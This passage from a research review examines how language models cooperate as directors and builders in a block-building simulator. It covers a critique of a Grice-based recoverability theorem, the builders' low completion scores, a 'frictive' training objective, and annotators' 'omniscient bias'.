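VanderHoeven and colleagues used the same simulator to study which faults in a message do the most harm. They started from four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975. Under these maxims, cooperative speakers say what is true (quality) and relevant (relation), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), and put it clearly (manner).

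By their theorem, when each player holds a private part of the facts, an instruction is fully actionable only if it obeys all four maxims. This involves two conditions. First, everything in the message must be true of the director's view, and at least part of it must not yet be true of the board. Second, the builder must be able to recover the whole content, which they measure as

recoverability = |said ∩ seen| / |said ∪ (seen but not yet built)|

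Here "said" is the set of facts the message conveys and "seen" is the set of facts in the director's view. The ratio must equal 1. They predict that breaking the first condition will lead to failed moves, because no right move exists, and that breaking the second will lead to legal but wrong moves.

The proof depends mostly on the definitions, which turn the maxims into conditions on the same sets. The second condition is also odd. If a director's wall still needs nine blocks and the director describes one of them perfectly, the ratio is 1/9. Only a message describing all nine would score 1, although the builder can place just one block per turn. Yet in their experiments, VanderHoeven and colleagues treat long messages as a sign that a director has broken the maxim of quantity.

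### Two blocks in twenty turns

The builder was tested with three prompts. One gave no advice on interpretation. The literal prompt told the builder to read messages "at face value". The pragmatic prompt, based on the maxims, asked it to consider which director had been most informative and whether anything was misleading, off topic or unclear. In half the games, the builder could also use a tool that estimated how far each director's instruction would advance the structure. Some games began with an empty board and others with part of the structure in place.

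The table shows how many percentage points of the structure the players completed, on average, with GPT-4.1-mini as the builder.

| Builder's prompt | GPT-4.1-mini directors, with tool | Without tool | GPT-5.4-mini directors, with tool | Without tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Literal | 6.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Pragmatic | 8.7 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 |

The best result, 8.7 points, amounts to about two blocks in 20 turns.

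The pragmatic prompt made a significant difference only in that one condition, and barely (*p* ≈ 0.05). Its advantage also depended on the wording. In a small test with two other versions of each prompt, one pragmatic version did better than its literal counterpart (6.8 points to 4.5) and the other did worse (4.8 to 9.3). The tool helped under every wording, but its estimates may contain information about the target that a human builder would have to get from the directors.

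Dividing the work between directors and a builder lowered performance more than limiting what each player could see. A single builder with all three views, and with legal moves suggested by the simulator, completed over 92 percent of the structure, a gain of more than 62 points. When all four players could see every view but still had to talk, they gained only 10.1 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 16.1 with GPT-5.4-mini. Hiding the views cut that gain by about half. The suggested moves account for some of the difference between the single builder and the team. All of these are small models, and larger ones might do much better.

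### Messages that misled or said too little

The clearest failures came from directors who asked for changes even though their own wall was already complete. When a GPT-5.4-mini builder followed such a director, 65 percent of its moves were legal, compared with 82 percent when it followed another director. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 48 and 73 percent. The simulator can check both the wall and the move, so this comparison doesn't require a judge. These unneeded requests also help explain why groups could lose progress. In the games that VanderHoeven and colleagues generated as training data, groups that started with two finished layers ended up 4.9 points worse off on average.

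Builders also made fewer legal moves when directors' messages contained more errors. A language model checked whether each message described a block in the director's view and gave its size and layer correctly. Getting the size right seemed to matter most. But the accuracy of a message was only very weakly correlated with whether the move was correct (about 0.06).

There is less evidence about messages that say too little. In the human exchange, "The long" left out the colour, and the builder asked for it. In Nath and colleagues' games, some directors named a long block and one of its two squares without making clear where the other end went, and the builder failed to place it. VanderHoeven and colleagues measured only message length, which detects padding better than omissions, and the shortest messages were not reliably worse. Putting two instructions in one message had almost no effect.

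GPT-5.4-mini, the stronger builder, made more legal moves from poor instructions than GPT-4.1-mini did, but hardly more fully correct ones. VanderHoeven and colleagues scored each move from 0 to 6. Only 9 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's moves fell in the lowest band, compared with 23 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, but the two had nearly the same share in the highest band (26 and 25 percent). The scoring favours guessing, since a request for clarification earns 1 point and any legal move earns at least 2, even if it puts the wrong block in the wrong place.

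One of the six points depends on whether the directors agree. A language model judges this by comparing their private thoughts with their public messages, looking for apparent agreement that hides doubt or disagreement. This is an attractive feature of the simulator, because nobody could have read Ruth's and Omar's thoughts. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its message.

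VanderHoeven and colleagues also trained open models to be better directors, using 6,201 pairs of messages from the same turn. In each pair, the preferred message was the one the builder had acted on, whether or not the move was right. The effect on completed structures was mixed. On a sample of ten games, the share of messages with the correct layer in the most improved model rose from 34 to 90 percent when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, but from 23 to 49 percent when GPT-5.4-mini was. GPT-4.1-mini also generated the training messages, which may have inflated its scores. The researchers ran the judge only once because repeated runs gave nearly the same scores, but that shows only that the judge is consistent, not that it is accurate.

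### Different evidence, different beliefs

*From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) distinguishes two reasons partners may fail to understand each other. In propositional asymmetry, people look at the same scene and reach different conclusions, as when a group weighs blocks on one scale and disagrees about the result. In perceptual asymmetry, they see different things, so the same phrase can pick out different objects even if everyone reasons well. OneCommon, the Map Task and the Lego puzzle all involve perceptual asymmetry.

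The distinction matters for a training method that Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs*, developed to make models question a partner's assumptions. Ordinary training on human preferences teaches a model to choose the best reply and takes for granted that it should reply at once. In their method, the model first chooses a type of action, which may be to clarify, verify, challenge, redirect or refuse, and then chooses the words. Training maximises the total over a conversation of

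task reward − λ × cost of interrupting − η × risk

where the risk covers errors such as overconfidence or contradicting what the partners have already established. Suppose both weights are 1, completing a move is worth 1 and an ambiguous instruction carries a risk of 0.5. Acting at once yields 0.5. If a question costs 0.1 and reduces the risk to 0.1, asking first yields 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model should ask.

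Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy describe four ways to build the risk estimate into training. Developers can add it to the reward, train on pairs of better and worse interventions, rank groups of replies, or limit how far each update may change the model when the risk is high. Earlier versions assumed that everyone saw the same scene.

Zhu and colleagues argue that when participants' views differ, a model should estimate the risk separately from each viewpoint and treat a difference between the two readings as a reason to intervene. They tested the idea on the Map Task phrases that Li, Gatt and Poesio had labelled, but did not train a model this way.

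Zhu and colleagues gave three models 200 phrases, half about duplicated landmarks that had caused trouble and half about identical landmarks that had not. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.94 when it saw only the giver's map and about 0.25 when it saw both maps. They conclude that having the right viewpoint helps more than having every viewpoint. But the models had to answer a different question in each condition. With the giver's map, they had to decide whether the phrase was ambiguous on that map, which they could do by counting landmarks. With both maps, they had to decide whether the two people meant the same landmark. A program that always detected a problem would have an F1 of 0.67 on the first question and 0.35 on the second, because 100 of the 200 phrases were problems for the first question and only 43 for the second.

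In a second experiment, closer to the proposal, a model interpreted each phrase once from the giver's map and once from the follower's, and flagged the phrase if the two interpretations differed. Both GPT-5 and Google's smaller Gemma 4 caught all 13 misunderstandings that the speakers soon repaired. When given both maps at once, GPT-5 caught 12 and Gemma caught 5. The improvement for Gemma is promising, but the measure doesn't include false alarms, so a program that flagged all 200 phrases would also have caught all 13.

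In their analysis of the conversations, speakers reached agreement about a landmark and then lost it again in 38.9 percent of cases when the landmark appeared twice on the giver's map, compared with 9.9 percent for identical landmarks. Yet the labels contain only 15 cases in which someone switched to another landmark without a question or clarification nearby. People did repair their misunderstandings, but the ambiguous name caused trouble again later, as with the vast meadow. A model would therefore have to remember that a name is ambiguous even after the partners have settled what it means.

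### Annotators and judges that see every view

Such findings depend on who does the labelling. Li and colleagues call the tendency of an annotator that sees both maps to underestimate what each person doesn't know, and to treat contradictions as noise, "omniscient bias". GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 showed this bias in the two-map experiment. When they missed a misunderstanding, their explanations often listed both of the giver's landmarks and then concluded that the speakers agreed.

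GPT-5 produced the labels, so the true number of silent switches may be well above 15. GPT-5 was also one of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested against those labels.

The judge of the Lego directors had a similar advantage because its prompt included the director's view of the target. A reader who already knows that the block is red, long and on the second layer can easily judge a vague message to be accurate. A stricter test would give the judge only the message and the board, which is all the builder has, and ask which block to place. The simulator could then check the answer against the target.
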